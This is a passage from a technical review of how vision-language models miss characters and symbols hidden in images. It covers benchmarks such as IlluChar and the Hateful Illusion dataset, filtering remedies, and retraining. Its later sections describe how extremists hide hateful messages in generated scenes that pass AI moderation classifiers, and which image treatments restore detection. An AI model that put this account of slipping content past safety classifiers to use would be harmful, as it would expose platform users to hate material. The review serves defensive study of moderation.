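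The agents also failed to notice such errors when they looked at their own output. In a hedge maze, a program treated a shadowed hedge as an open path and joined two openings that had no route between them. The agent viewed a picture of this false route and accepted it. Zhang and colleagues conclude that tools shift the difficulty from seeing the image to checking the results.

An agent would probably find hidden patterns easier than mazes in one respect, because shrinking an image takes a single line of code and doesn't require the program to tell a hedge from a shadow. If the question mentions hidden content, an agent could make copies at five or six sizes and look at each. It would still have to recognise the pattern in one of the copies and choose between conflicting answers. Accepting a wrong answer from a bad copy would be much like accepting the false route. If the question doesn't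 mention hidden content, the agent would also need a reason to try shrinking the image.

No published study appears to have tested a model on hidden-pattern images while giving it tools to shrink or blur them. The nearest test, *Seeing the Evidence, Missing the Answer* (Wang, 2026), gave a VLM tools for drawing lines, cropping, comparing regions side by side and isolating colour channels. The images were classic optical illusions, some altered so that the apparent difference was real or absent, and the instructions prescribed which tools to use for each type of question. The model could locate things to the pixel but often drew the wrong conclusion from its own markings. Without tools, VLMs overwhelmingly reported the illusion whether or not the image had been altered. A hidden-pattern test with tools would therefore need many images with nothing hidden, because an agent that examines many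 processed copies has many chances to find something that isn't there.

For now, a developer can avoid relying on the model's judgement by shrinking every image automatically. Liu and colleagues measured that Qwen2.5-VL-7B took 84 milliseconds to answer from a 40-pixel copy and 139 milliseconds from the original, so checking both would take less than a quarter of a second. The coding agents on *ActiveVision* took 12 to 15 minutes per image and cost between $2.74 and $7.63. An agent might be worth some of that expense if it chose a better size for a difficult image, but nobody has yet shown that it would.

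## IlluChar: hidden characters and the role of fine detail

Blurring and shrinking images help models find hidden patterns, so fine detail must somehow interfere with this. In March 2026, Tu and colleagues proposed that fine detail draws a model's attention away from the pattern, and they designed a remedy based on that idea. They tested it on IlluChar, a collection of hidden digits, letters and Chinese characters whose sizes vary so much that no single level of blur works for all of them.

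### The images

Each IlluChar image is 1,000 pixels square. The hidden characters come from a list of 10 digits, 52 upper- and lower-case letters and 170 common Chinese characters. A large character measures at least 600 pixels along its longer side, a medium one 200 to 500 and a small one at most 150.

For 1,053 of the images, Stable Diffusion and a ControlNet made for QR codes generated a scene around the characters. The scenes show traditional Chinese buildings, a cyberpunk city or a valley in winter.

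The other 2,560 images contain only noise, which a program draws without an image generator. The program fills the canvas with a texture and changes one property of that texture inside the characters. It changes the width of the stripes in a grating and the size of the dots in a field of dots. Another texture consists of tiny typed symbols, with one set inside the characters and another outside.

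Tu and colleagues removed 5.5% of the images, all of them scenes, because the generator had destroyed the characters. The human scores below therefore apply to images that someone had already judged readable.

### Scores on scenes and noise

Each prompt stated that the image contained, for example, a number or a word, and asked what it was. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| | Plain characters | Scenes, all sizes | Noise, large | Noise, medium | Noise, small |
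|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | not tested | 99.0 | 98.9 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-5.2 | 89.1 | 3.3 | 3.1 | 2.9 | 26.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.9 | 5.2 | 1.7 | 17.1 | 74.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87.5 | 3.5 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 0.3 |
| GLM-4.5V | 95.3 | 4.9 | 1.3 | 26.3 | 75.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 97.7 | 4.4 | 0.9 | 16.4 | 55.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 93.2 | 3.8 | 0.6 | 11.4 | 48.7 |

Five of the six models could read a good share of the small characters in noise, so models do not automatically fail when a pattern is hidden. The sixth, Claude Sonnet 4.5, got about 2 in 700 right.

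Tu and colleagues conclude that scenes are harder than noise for most models. This holds for small characters, where scene scores ranged from 4.0% to 13.3%, although only 75 scenes contain them. With large characters, however, all six models did slightly worse on noise than on scenes. The averages exaggerate the difficulty of scenes for most models because large characters make up about two-thirds of the scene images but less than half of the noise images.

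The ten participants had no time limit and squinted or moved back from the images. When each image appeared for only one second, their accuracy fell from 99% to 60.0%. The models got one fixed view, so 99% is too high a human score for comparing vision alone. But one second leaves little time to think, so 60% probably understates what people could do with a fixed view. Both figures are far above the models' scores on scenes.

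Asking a model to imagine squinting did not have the same effect as actual squinting. With a prompt that described squinting and stepping back, Qwen3-VL-8B's score on scenes rose from 3.8% to 3.9%.

### Splitting an image into waves

To measure fine detail, Tu and colleagues used the Fourier transform, which breaks an image down into waves:

$$F(u,v) = \sum_{x=0}^{H-1}\sum_{y=0}^{W-1} I(x,y)\, e^{-j2\pi\left(\frac{ux}{H}+\frac{vy}{W}\right)}$$

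$I(x,y)$ is the brightness of the pixel in row $x$ and column $y$, $H$ and $W$ are the image's height and width, and $j$ is the square root of $-1$. The exponential describes a wave with $u$ light-dark cycles from top to bottom and $v$ from left to right. The formula multiplies every pixel by the value of the wave at that point and adds the results. The total is large if the image gets lighter and darker in step with the wave.

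The spectral energy combines all the waves of about the same fineness, whatever their direction:

$$E(r) = \sum_{r \le \sqrt{u^2+v^2} < r+1} |F(u,v)|^2$$

Here $r$ is the number of cycles across the image. In the earlier one-dimensional example, a row of twelve grey pixels, the texture alternates with every pixel. This makes 6 cycles, and $E(6)$ is 360,000. The figure darkens the row once, so its slowest wave has 1 cycle, and $E(1)$ is about 56,000. The texture therefore has more than six times as much energy as that wave. A filter that deletes everything above 3 cycles removes the texture completely and leaves a blurred version of the figure.

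Tu and colleagues found that hidden-pattern images have much more energy than plain characters at 300 to 400 cycles and at 500 or more. But so would almost any detailed picture, even one that hides nothing, so this difference does not explain why models fail.

A texture's energy is also a poor guide to how much it interferes. In the moderation images of Peng and colleagues, waves shorter than 16 pixels hold only 2.2% of the energy, excluding average brightness, yet blurring the images raised Qwen3.5-9B's transcription score by 5 to 14 points.

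### Attention and fine detail

The evidence for the attention account comes from an experiment with CLIP's image encoder. Attention determines how much each part of an image contributes to the vectors the encoder computes. Tu and colleagues mapped the parts with the highest attention scores and measured how much of that area lay on the characters. The share was nearly 100% for plain characters and 59.6% for hidden ones.

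The researchers then kept the coarse waves and deleted more and more of the fine ones. The share on the characters rose to 73.7%. When they also shrank the filtered image and placed it on a white canvas, the share reached 88.3%. They call the effect "high-frequency attention bias".

The rise to 73.7% is good evidence that detail affects where CLIP's attention goes, because only the detail changed. The 88.3% is harder to interpret because shrinking the picture surrounds it with blank white space. Attention might have moved towards the characters only because there is little to attend to in that space.

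The detail responsible is also coarser than the term "fine detail" suggests. CLIP usually shrinks an image to 224 pixels wide before processing it, and an image of that width can hold at most 112 cycles. The waves of 300 or more cycles that distinguish hidden-pattern images in the energy measurements would therefore hardly reach the encoder. The detail that interferes with recognition must lie mostly below 112 cycles, where each wave is at least 9 pixels long in the original image. Leaves, windows and roof tiles are often about that size, and they count as fine detail only relative to the hidden character.

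Tu and colleagues repeated the analysis on two of the six models in the test, because CLIP is not one of them. For Qwen3-VL-8B, they used the model's internal attention maps. Gemini 2.5 Pro's internals are not public, so they covered random parts of the image and observed how the output changed. In both models, removing fine detail moved attention back to the characters and raised accuracy.

This still does not show that misplaced attention causes the errors. Filtering changes the image, and that change could separately improve the vectors and shift the attention. More than half of CLIP's strongest attention was already on the characters before filtering, whereas the models that Tu and colleagues tested read only about 3% to 5% of the characters in scenes.

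Peng and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B to read hidden text and then replaced the image vectors on and around the strokes with the average background vector. Accuracy fell from 90.5% to 71.5%, while replacing the same number of background vectors had almost no effect. The stroke vectors matter, but the model still read most of the text without them, so the encoder must have spread information about the characters to other parts of the grid. A map of where a model attends is therefore an incomplete guide to what it can read.

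The broader claim that fine detail interferes has stronger support. Peng and colleagues limited Qwen3.5-9B to 64 vectors per image, and it scored 29.2 out of 100. When they removed more detail but kept the number of vectors at 64, it scored 67.0. Contrast equalisation again did not help, and the model scored 25.9 with it and 26.4 on untreated images. The lowest score, 11.2, came from removing the middle frequencies and keeping both the coarse and the fine ones. Text evidently needs some of those middle frequencies, so a good filter has to remove fine detail without removing too much of the middle range.

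### Three filtered copies and the original

The remedy, Strategy of Multi-Scale Perception (SMSP), gives the model the original image and three copies, each filtered and shrunk by a different amount. It requires no training.

To make a copy of a 1,000-pixel image, a program does the following:

1. It computes the Fourier transform.
2. It deletes every wave with more than $500\lambda$ cycles, where 500 is half the image's width and $\lambda$ is a threshold between 0 and 1.
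3. It turns the remaining waves back into an image.
4. It shrinks the result by a factor $s$ and pastes it in the middle of a white canvas of the original size.

Tu and colleagues chose the strongest and mildest settings by trying several on small sets of very large and very small characters. The middle setting is the geometric mean of the other two, which for the thresholds is $\sqrt{0.012 \times 0.05} \approx 0.0245$.

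| Copy | Threshold $\lambda$ | Cycles kept | Scale $s$ | Width of shrunken picture | Cycles across a 600-pixel character | Cycles across a 150-pixel character |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest | 0.012 | 6 | 0.1 | 100 pixels | 3.6 | 0.9 |
| Middle | 0.0245 | 12 | 0.2 | 200 pixels | 7.2 | 1.8 |
| Mildest | 0.05 | 25 | 0.4 | 400 pixels | 15 | 3.8 |

A cycle is one dark stroke and one light gap. The strongest copy keeps 3.6 cycles across a large character, enough to show the three bars of an E, but less than one across a small character, which becomes a smudge. The mildest copy keeps almost four cycles across the small character but leaves much more texture around a large one.

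With SMSP, Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on all the hidden characters rose from 13.0% to 84.0%. On scenes alone it rose from 3.8% to 77.2%, compared with 44.8% for the single fixed filter from *Illusory VQA*. The commercial models gained less on scenes, with Gemini 2.5 Pro reaching 56.6%, GPT-5.2 50.2% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 41.9%. Tu and colleagues do not explain the difference. Claude and GPT-5.2 also had the lowest accuracy on large plain characters, at 75.0% and 77.2%, so hiding the characters accounts for only part of their errors.

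### What each part of the remedy contributes

Tu and colleagues removed parts of SMSP in turn and retested Qwen3-VL-8B. The table combines the scores for scenes and noise, and its first row is a weighted average of the separate scores.

| Images given to the model | Large | Medium | Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original only | 1.3 | 10.0 | 44.6 |
| Original and all three copies | 77.2 | 92.1 | 92.0 |
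| Copies shrunk but not filtered | 31.8 | 84.3 | 87.9 |
| Copies filtered but not shrunk | 42.8 | 88.9 | 91.2 |
| Original and strongest copy | 76.1 | 65.4 | 47.0 |
| Original and middle copy | 54.3 | 90.5 | 74.7 |
| Original and mildest copy | 15.1 | 87.2 | 88.0 |

Each single copy works best for characters of the size it suits, which is a good argument for sending several.

The effects of filtering and shrinking are harder to separate. A picture 100 pixels wide can hold at most 50 cycles, so shrinking also filters the image, but less strongly. For large characters, most of the improvement came from the additional filtering down to 6 cycles. This again suggests that the main obstacle is fairly coarse texture, between 6 and 50 cycles.

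Shrinking also seems to help for a reason unrelated to texture. On large plain characters, which have no texture to remove, SMSP raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 77.2% to 87.9% and Claude's from 75.0% to 86.6%. Models may be less used to a single character that fills the whole image. The smallest copy reduces a 600-pixel character to 60 pixels, which is closer to the size of print in an ordinary photograph or document. Part of the gain on hidden characters could have the same cause, which the attention account does not cover.

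### Cost and side effects

Tu and colleagues report that SMSP increased Qwen3-VL-8B's time per image from 1.08 to 1.43 seconds and its input from 1,023 to 2,949 tokens, which represent image vectors and pieces of text. Each additional image adds 963 tokens, so 2,949 corresponds to three images, but SMSP sends four. The correct number is probably about 3,900. In a separate test with Qwen2.5-VL-7B and smaller images, Liu and colleagues found that time rose from 139 to 374 milliseconds and input from 384 to 1,400 tokens.

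On ordinary questions, Qwen3-VL-8B with SMSP scored 46.5% on SimpleVQA, 68.0% on MMStar and 71.0% on RealWorldQA, all within three points of its usual scores. Without the original image, it scored 5.0%, 25.5% and 44.0%. All the scores are multiples of 0.5, which suggests samples of about 200 questions, too few to detect a small drop in score.

Adding a filtered view can also lower a model's scores. When Peng and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-9B a one-eighth-scale copy alongside each original image, its score on AI2D, a set of questions about diagrams, fell from 86.7 to 52.4. Its score on questions about documents barely changed. The two studies used different models, copies and prompts, and it is unclear which caused the drop, so a developer would have to check each combination.

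### An independent test

Liu and colleagues tested their own version of SMSP with Qwen2.5-VL-7B on FreqBlind, their set of hidden outlines and four-letter strings. Their version beat plain shrinking on both but, like shrinking, did poorly at the lowest strength.

| Strength of the guiding image | Outlines, SMSP | Strings, SMSP |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 12.7 | 17.6 |
| 1.5 | 40.1 | 80.2 |
| 2.0 | 47.2 | 92.3 |

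On HC-Bench, the same version named 19.6% of the hidden objects and read 10.7% of the Latin words. With a prompt stating that scene elements formed a word, it read 42.9% of the words. A single copy 85 pixels wide had read more words with either prompt.

Liu and colleagues did not replicate the published procedure exactly. They calculated the cut-off from the full width of the image instead of half of it. On their 512-pixel images, they kept 6, 12 and 25 cycles, about twice as many as the published procedure would keep. A stricter filter might have done better or worse.

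As in HC-Bench, every image in IlluChar contains something hidden, but Liu and colleagues also measured false alarms for SMSP. When they allowed the answer "none", the model reported a hidden object in 9.0% of ordinary photographs and 2.0% of dense textures. With the same prompt, it correctly named only 3.9% of the faintest hidden outlines.

### Size, script and string length

Tu and colleagues conclude from the untreated scores that models do worse as characters get larger. But they made characters smaller by fitting longer strings into the same canvas, so string length changes along with size. Their example of a large item is one Chinese character, their medium example is the word "you" and their small example is "24681357". There are 232 large items and 232 characters on the list, so each large item is presumably a different character shown alone. About 73% of the large items would then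 be Chinese characters.

Chinese characters are harder for models to read than Latin letters, regardless of the characters' size. In a pilot study, Tu and colleagues tested three models on single large characters in scenes, and the models read almost no Chinese characters. Peng and colleagues scored the two scripts separately on 1,035 moderation images that contained both. Claude Opus 5 scored 14.3 on Chinese characters and 33.5 on Latin letters, and GPT-6 Astra scored 7.9 and 20.9.

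Script can't explain the whole difference, though. Digits and letters make up about 27% of the large items. If GLM-4.5V had failed on every large Chinese character in noise but read the large digits and letters as often as it read the small strings (75.7% of the time), it would have scored about 20% on the large items, rather than the 1.3% it actually scored.

The length of the string might explain some of the rest. A row of eight digits may be easier to notice than a single huge numeral because it looks like a line of text. Showing the same single character at three sizes would separate the effect of size from that of length, but Tu and colleagues do not report such a test.

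### Training instead of extra views

Tu and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-4B on 2,500 IlluChar images. Its accuracy on the remaining images rose from 11.6% to 22.9%, compared with 77.9% for SMSP, and it got no better at finding hidden animals. They conclude that training alone cannot reliably replace the filtered copies.

Later work contradicts the general conclusion. Peng and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B, the student, using a frozen copy of the model as the teacher. The teacher receives the original image, a one-eighth-scale copy and the correct transcription, while the student receives only the original. At each step of the student's answer, training moves its probabilities for the next piece of text towards the teacher's.

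The student's score on the moderation images rose from 26.5 to 88.6, with no extra view at test time. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same examples reached 72.5. The training images were synthetic and the test images came from a working moderation system, so the model had learned more than the appearance of one set of images. Its scores on three general tests fell by between 1.5% and about 5% of their original values.

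Most of the improvement came from the vision part. Training only that part gave 71.1, compared with 29.3 for training only the language part. This agrees with the Turing Eye Test and probably helps explain the weak result of Tu and colleagues, who adjusted the model through small sets of added weights and may not have changed its vision enough.

The teacher method does not work for every model. It raised InternVL 3.5-8B from 12.1 to 73.4, but Ministral 3-3B reached only 12.5, compared with 48.1 from ordinary fine-tuning. Ministral's teacher often wrote about something other than the correct answer it had been given.

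In *ArmorOCR*, Cao, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-VL-8B in a similar way, with a teacher that saw resized, stretched or rotated images. Accuracy rose from 5.7% to 82.9% on text blended into AI-generated pictures, but the trained model read only 8.2% of the "AI illusions" in another collection, SmuggleBench. Training can teach a model to read hidden text from the original image, but that ability may not carry over to other collections.

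### Scores of newer models

No IlluChar scores appear to have been published for the models released since March 2026. Tests on other collections suggest that the problem persists. In August 2026, Cao and colleagues reported that Gemini 3 Flash read 17.1% of the text blended into AI-generated pictures, GLM 5.3 Flash 11.4% and Kimi-K3 5.7%. The percentages imply only about 35 images, so the ranking of the models is unreliable.

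In October 2026, Peng and colleagues published results for several newer models on older tests. The table shows accuracy on the 56 hidden texts of HC-Bench and the word error rate (lower is better) on hidden strings from *Illusory VQA*.

| | HC-Bench text, original | HC-Bench text, one-eighth scale | Word error rate, original | Word error rate, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 5.4 | 19.6 | 166.5 | 83.5 |
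| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.4 | 33.9 | 190.1 | 70.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.8 | 12.5 | 119.6 | 65.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B after training | 44.6 | 46.4 | 67.0 | 64.9 |

The HC-Bench scores are a limited measure of the gap between people and machines, because two readers who were allowed to squint recovered only 35.7% of the texts on average. Some of the texts may be too faint, and others are in scripts the readers may not have known. Gemini 3.1 Pro did about as well as the readers when it was given shrunken copies. The strings from *Illusory VQA* allow a better comparison, since people had a word error rate of 31% to 33% on them, about half the lowest rate in the table.

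GPT-6 Astra's score of 8.3 on the moderation images, the lowest among the newer models, may reflect how readily it declines to answer as well as what it can see. It scored zero on 947 of the 1,076 images, and in 561 of those cases it replied that it could not read the text or view the image. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro never did this with the original images. Their zero scores came from wrong transcriptions and empty answers, in similar numbers.

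All of these models worked from images that someone else had prepared. *VACoT* (2025) instead describes a model trained to choose its own image operations while it answers. On AdvOCR, a set of 100 images with text that models tend to miss, it read 55% in the comparison by Cao and colleagues, while GPT-5 read 17% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 23%. Separate scores were published for real and synthetic images but not for hidden patterns, so it is unclear how often the model found a hidden word by choosing to shrink the image.

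## Hateful messages hidden in harmless scenes

Extremists began hiding hateful messages in AI-generated scenes around September 2023, when the "OBEY" picture appeared. A platform that relies on a model to screen images may publish a message that the model fails to detect but users can read.

### Evidence of real use

In *For the Lulz?*, an article for the Global Network on Extremism and Technology, Cauberghs (2023) examined AI-generated hate memes on the message board 4chan. Some of the memes hid Nazi symbols, images of Hitler, an antisemitic caricature or racist slogans. The hateful content of earlier AI memes had been fairly obvious. Cauberghs dates the change to the weeks after Hamas attacked Israel on October 7, 2023, when users were urging each other to hide such content "in plain sight".

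*Propaganda for Fun*, an undated article by the US Anti-Defamation League (ADL), gives later examples from Telegram, Gab, X and TikTok. It also describes an offline case from April 20, 2024, Hitler's birthday, when a white supremacist group rented three roadside billboards near Detroit. One showed a mountain range, apparently AI-generated, with an image of Hitler hidden in it. The billboard company apologised and said the messages had been discreet enough to pass its filters. The ADL described such offline use as "not yet widespread".

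According to *Generative Hate*, an undated briefing from Australia's Online Hate Prevention Institute, images with hidden words became common in late 2023. But neither the briefing nor the other two sources give a number. All three organisations look for hate, so their examples show that the practice exists on several platforms but not how common it is. The moderation images of Peng and colleagues confirm that hidden text reaches a working moderation system, but they don't show how often.

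### The Hateful Illusion dataset

Qu and colleagues presented the first large collection of such images at ICCV, a computer vision conference, in October 2025. They started with 25 hateful words and phrases, most of them suggested by a language model, and 45 pictures of hate symbols. They dropped those that GPT-4o judged neither hateful nor sensitive, which left 23 texts and 39 pictures. They then combined each of these 62 messages with 30 scenes, such as a forest or a desert, to make 1,860 images.

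Three members of the team judged the images in two rounds. In the first, they looked at the original and recorded whether they could immediately see any message from the list. If they couldn't, they looked at blurred and shrunken copies in the second round. A majority vote decided each case.

| | Words | Symbols | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible at once | 248 | 783 | 1,031 |
| Visible only in the second round | 356 | 184 | 540 |
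| Not visible | 86 | 203 | 289 |
| Total | 690 | 1,170 | 1,860 |

The 1,571 images in the first two rows make up the dataset. In about two-thirds of them, the hidden message is obvious, at least to someone who knows what to look for. Words needed the second round much more often than symbols did, but the team used different generation settings for the two, so this doesn't show that words are easier to hide.

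To measure how well the annotators agreed, Qu and colleagues used Fleiss' kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ is the average share of annotator pairs that gave an image the same label, and $P_e$ is the share that would agree if everyone assigned labels at random in the same overall proportions. Kappa was 0.860 for words, 0.725 for symbols and 0.783 overall. If the annotators used the three labels about as often as the final classes occur (55%, 29% and 16%), $P_e$ would be about 0.42, and a kappa of 0.783 would mean two annotators agreed on about 87% of images.

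This is good agreement, but it doesn't show how many people would notice the messages unprompted. The annotators knew all 62 messages, and a faint shape is much easier to recognise for someone with a list that includes the right answer. Having the same list also makes annotators more likely to agree. The figure of 1,571 is best read as the number of images in which an informed viewer can find the message.

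### Viewers who did not expect a hidden word

In *When Harmful Content Gets Camouflaged*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested people who had no such list. (They are not the team behind HC-Bench.) Their benchmark, CamHarmTI, consists of more than 4,500 posts that combine an image with text. Each post has a sentence with one word missing, and the image hides that word. In one of the three types of image, parts of the scene form the letters, as in the Hateful Illusion dataset.

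The researchers showed 114 people six posts each, two of each type, without mentioning hidden words. When the scene in a post formed words, participants judged the post harmful 71% of the time on phones and 64% of the time on desktop computers. Four other people, who knew the images contained words, read 95.75% of them.

The first result is hard to interpret. The incomplete sentence prompts viewers to search the picture for the missing word, but a hateful image on social media may come without such a prompt. Participants also judged only whether a post was harmful, and all six posts were, so a suspicious person could score well without finding any hidden words. The study still makes it plausible that many unprepared viewers find such words, though probably fewer than the 95.75% who find them when told to look.

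### What the moderation classifiers flagged

A moderation classifier takes an image without a question and outputs whether the image is unsafe. Qu and colleagues tested four commercial services and two open models. The open models were Q16, a CLIP-based classifier that researchers have used to find unsafe images in large training collections, and the safety checker built into Stable Diffusion.

The table shows the percentage of images that each classifier flagged. The plain messages are the original texts and symbols with no scene around them. The last column gives false alarms on generated scenes that hide a harmless digit.

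| Classifier | Plain words | Plain symbols | Hidden words | Hidden symbols | Hidden digits (harmless) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q16 | 69.6 | 84.6 | 20.9 | 24.5 | 17 |
| Stable Diffusion safety checker | 65.2 | 23.1 | 3.3 | 3.6 | 2 |
| Microsoft, multimodal service | 21.7 | 43.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Google SafeSearch | 0 | 15.4 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 3 |
| Microsoft, image service | 0 | 12.8 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
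| OpenAI Omni | 4.3 | 2.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1 |

Q16 has the highest accuracy on hidden messages, at 20.9% for words and 24.5% for symbols. These figures don't count false alarms, and Q16 also flagged 17% of the harmless digits. Its balanced accuracy is only about 52% on words and 54% on symbols. Most of its lead over the other classifiers therefore comes from flagging more images of any kind.

The paper describes the false-alarm rates as consistently low and takes this as a sign that the models are generally reliable on safe images. This is weak evidence for most of the classifiers, because they flag almost nothing and so would rarely raise a false alarm anyway.

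The four commercial services missed at least 78% of the words and 56% of the symbols even when nothing concealed them. Hiding can't explain these misses, so the classifiers either don't recognize the messages or don't treat them as violations. OpenAI's service, Omni, is the clearest case. OpenAI's *Moderation*, the documentation for the service as of August 2026, lists hate as a text-only category and states that an image sent without text gets a score of 0 for it. Qu and colleagues counted an unsafe flag from Omni in any category. But if hate was already a text-only category when they ran the test, Omni could flag a swastika only under another category, such as violence. In that case, its 1.0% on hidden symbols is not evidence about its vision.

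Other drops are informative because the classifier recognised a fair share of the plain messages. Q16 fell by 49 points on words and 60 on symbols. The safety checker fell from 65.2% to 3.3% on words, and Microsoft's multimodal service from 43.6% to 0.2% on symbols. The safety checker is meant to stop unsafe images as people generate them, but it would have blocked only 3.0% of the 1,860 images.

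### What the VLMs flagged

Qu and colleagues asked the nine VLMs a yes-or-no question about whether an image contained hateful, offensive or inappropriate content. They averaged the results of three direct prompts, which ranged from giving no hint to stating that the image was an illusion. A separate step-by-step prompt told the model to blur the image, shrink it, raise its contrast and look for a pattern before answering. The table shows the percentage of images flagged by each of five of these models.

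| VLM | Plain words | Plain symbols | Hidden words, direct | Hidden symbols, direct | Hidden words, step by step | Hidden symbols, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100 | 100 | 2.3 | 3.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Gemini-2 | 87.0 | 89.7 | 3.0 | 4.3 | 2.7 | 3.7 |
| Qwen-VL | 73.9 | 82.1 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 26.1 | 59.0 | 2.2 | 4.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| LLaVA-Next | 8.7 | 43.6 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 10.2 | 9.0 |

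GPT-4o scored perfectly on the plain messages because the team had removed every message it did not call hateful. The score is therefore useless for ranking GPT-4o against other models. It is an excellent control, however, because GPT-4o recognised all 62 messages as hateful and then missed about 97% of the images that hid them. Gemini-2 was not used to select the messages, and its score drops by nearly as much.

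GPT-4o flagged 5.3% of the hidden words and 4.0% of the hidden symbols in images whose message the annotators saw at once, so subtlety doesn't explain the misses either.

The paper reports that the step-by-step prompt brought a limited improvement, but on hidden words eight of the nine models scored lower with it than with the direct prompts. The models had no tools for carrying out the steps, so the prompt helped as little as the imagined squinting did in the IlluChar test.

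LLaVA-Next was the exception. Its scores of 10.2% and 9.0% are the highest of any VLM in the study, but they probably don't reflect better vision. The model flagged only 8.7% of the plain words and 9% of the harmless digits. Qu and colleagues don't specify which prompt produced the false-alarm figure. If it was the step-by-step prompt, LLaVA-Next flagged hateful and harmless pictures about equally often.

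All nine models date from early 2025 or before, so the exact scores are weak evidence about current ones.

### Naming the message

A model might see a hidden symbol and still answer "no", perhaps because it applies a narrower definition of hateful content than the researchers do. Qu and colleagues therefore also asked the VLMs open questions about what the images contained, and added 260 images that hide a digit from 0 to 9. Recognizing a digit requires no knowledge of extremism and raises no question of policy.

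Gemini-2 named the most digits, at 9.5%, followed by GPT-4o at 7.4%, and Qwen-VL named none. This is the clearest evidence in the study that the models fail to pick up the pattern itself. One flaw is that one of the three prompts asked only what the model saw, and describing the scenery is a reasonable reply. But the other two prompts asked explicitly about hidden content, so the vague one can't account for scores this low.

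GPT-4o named 5.6% of the hateful words and 6.5% of the symbols. A language model marked the answers, and its marks for symbols matched human marks 94.0% of the time. That 6% error rate is about as large as GPT-4o's score on symbols, so small differences between models' symbol scores mean little.

CamHarmTI gave similar results with 12 models. The highest score on words formed by the scene was 2.1%. The abstract lists this as ChatGPT-4o's score, but the results table lists it for LLaVA-1.5-7B and shows 0.3% for ChatGPT-4o. When objects such as seashells spelled out words in plain view, ChatGPT-4o read 90.6% of the words. The model can evidently read letters made of unusual materials but struggles when the letters are also parts of a scene.

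### Grouping by scene in CLIP's vectors

To find out why the models fail, Qu and colleagues examined CLIP's image encoder, which Q16, the safety checker and several of the open VLMs use. They made three comparisons.

1. They drew a map of the images with t-SNE, a method that turns long vectors into points on a plane and tries to keep similar vectors close together. Images of the same scene formed clusters, whichever message they contained.
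2. They measured the similarity between each image's vector and two text vectors, one for the description of the scene and one for the message. The images were closer to the descriptions.
3. They mapped the parts of an image that CLIP linked to particular words. For "truck" or "red bricks", the map highlighted the right places. For the name of the hidden symbol, it did not.

All three results show that the scene dominates CLIP's vectors, but not that the message is absent from them. Suppose each vector is the sum of a scene part of length 10 and a message part of length 1, and that different parts are at right angles. Two images with the same scene and different messages are then $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.4$ apart, while two with the same message in different scenes are about 14 apart. A map of these vectors would show only clusters of scenes, but a classifier that used only the message parts could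 still distinguish all the messages.

The similarity comparison has a related weakness, because a long description that the generator followed in detail should match the image better than the name of one symbol does. A more informative test would check whether the image is closer to its own message than to the other 61 messages.

Qu and colleagues suggest three reasons for the failure. CLIP's training images mostly predate AI-generated illusions, captions describe the obvious content, and CLIP computes one fixed vector for each image, whereas people can shift their attention. The first two are plausible, but the third can't be a hard limit, because the best classifier in the paper is a retrained CLIP that still computes one fixed vector per image.

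### Blurring first and raising contrast second

Qu and colleagues then altered the images and reran the same models. The table shows the percentage of hateful images flagged after some of these treatments. Contrast equalisation spreads an image's brightness values over the whole range from black to white. The gradient treatment replaces each pixel with a measure of how sharply brightness changes there, which leaves mainly outlines.

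| Treatment | GPT-4o | Gemini-2 | Q16 | Microsoft, multimodal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 1 | 21 | 0 |
| Shrinking | 18 | 17 | 22 | 0 |
| Blur | 52 | 24 | 26 | 2 |
| Contrast equalisation | 4 | 1 | 33 | 1 |
| Equalisation, then blur | 52 | 20 | 26 | 3 |
| Blur, then equalisation | 70 | 41 | 82 | 7 |
| Gradient | 2 | 0 | 53 | 0 |

Blurring and then equalising worked best, and the order of the two steps made a large difference. In the row of twelve grey pixels from the start, averaging first removes the texture and leaves only two values, 100 and 150, which equalising then stretches to 0 and 255. Equalising first stretches the texture along with the figure, and averaging then gives 76.5 and 178.5, a difference of only 102.

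The treatments barely helped the commercial moderation services, none of which flagged more than 7% of the images after any treatment. This is to be expected, since their classifiers mostly fail to flag the plain messages.

For the other models, the main gap in the evidence is false alarms, which Qu and colleagues measured on untreated digits but do not report for treated ones. GPT-4o's 70% would correspond to a balanced accuracy of about 84% if it flagged 3% of treated harmless images, but only 60% if it flagged half of them. Q16's rise to 82% looks especially doubtful, because the gradient treatment alone took it from 21% to 53% while GPT-4o and Gemini-2 stayed near zero. Q16 may just tend to flag stark, colourless pictures. Chen and Soydaner, who later trained a detector on this dataset, found that simple filters without training reached at most about 60% balanced accuracy.

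### Training a classifier

The second remedy is a CLIP-based classifier trained for this task. Qu and colleagues combined their 1,571 hateful images with about 1,500 similar images that hide harmless things, such as digits, an apple or the word "chair". They used four-fifths of the images for training and the rest for testing. The test set contains both kinds of image in about equal numbers, so accuracy has its usual meaning here.

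| Method | CLIP unchanged | CLIP retrained |
|---|---|---|
| An added classification layer | 62.2 | 82.3 |
| Learned prompts | 63.7 | 93.8 |

The first method adds one layer that sorts CLIP's image vectors into hateful and harmless. The second learns two prompt vectors, one per class, and picks the class whose vector better matches the image. With CLIP unchanged, both methods did somewhat better than guessing, but most of the improvement came from retraining CLIP, as it had on IllusionBench.

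CamHarmTI supports the same conclusion. Training only the vision encoder of Qwen2.5-VL-7B raised the model's score on words formed by the scene from 0.5% to 89.3%. Training only the encoder's early layers worked nearly as well, while training its middle or late layers helped much less.

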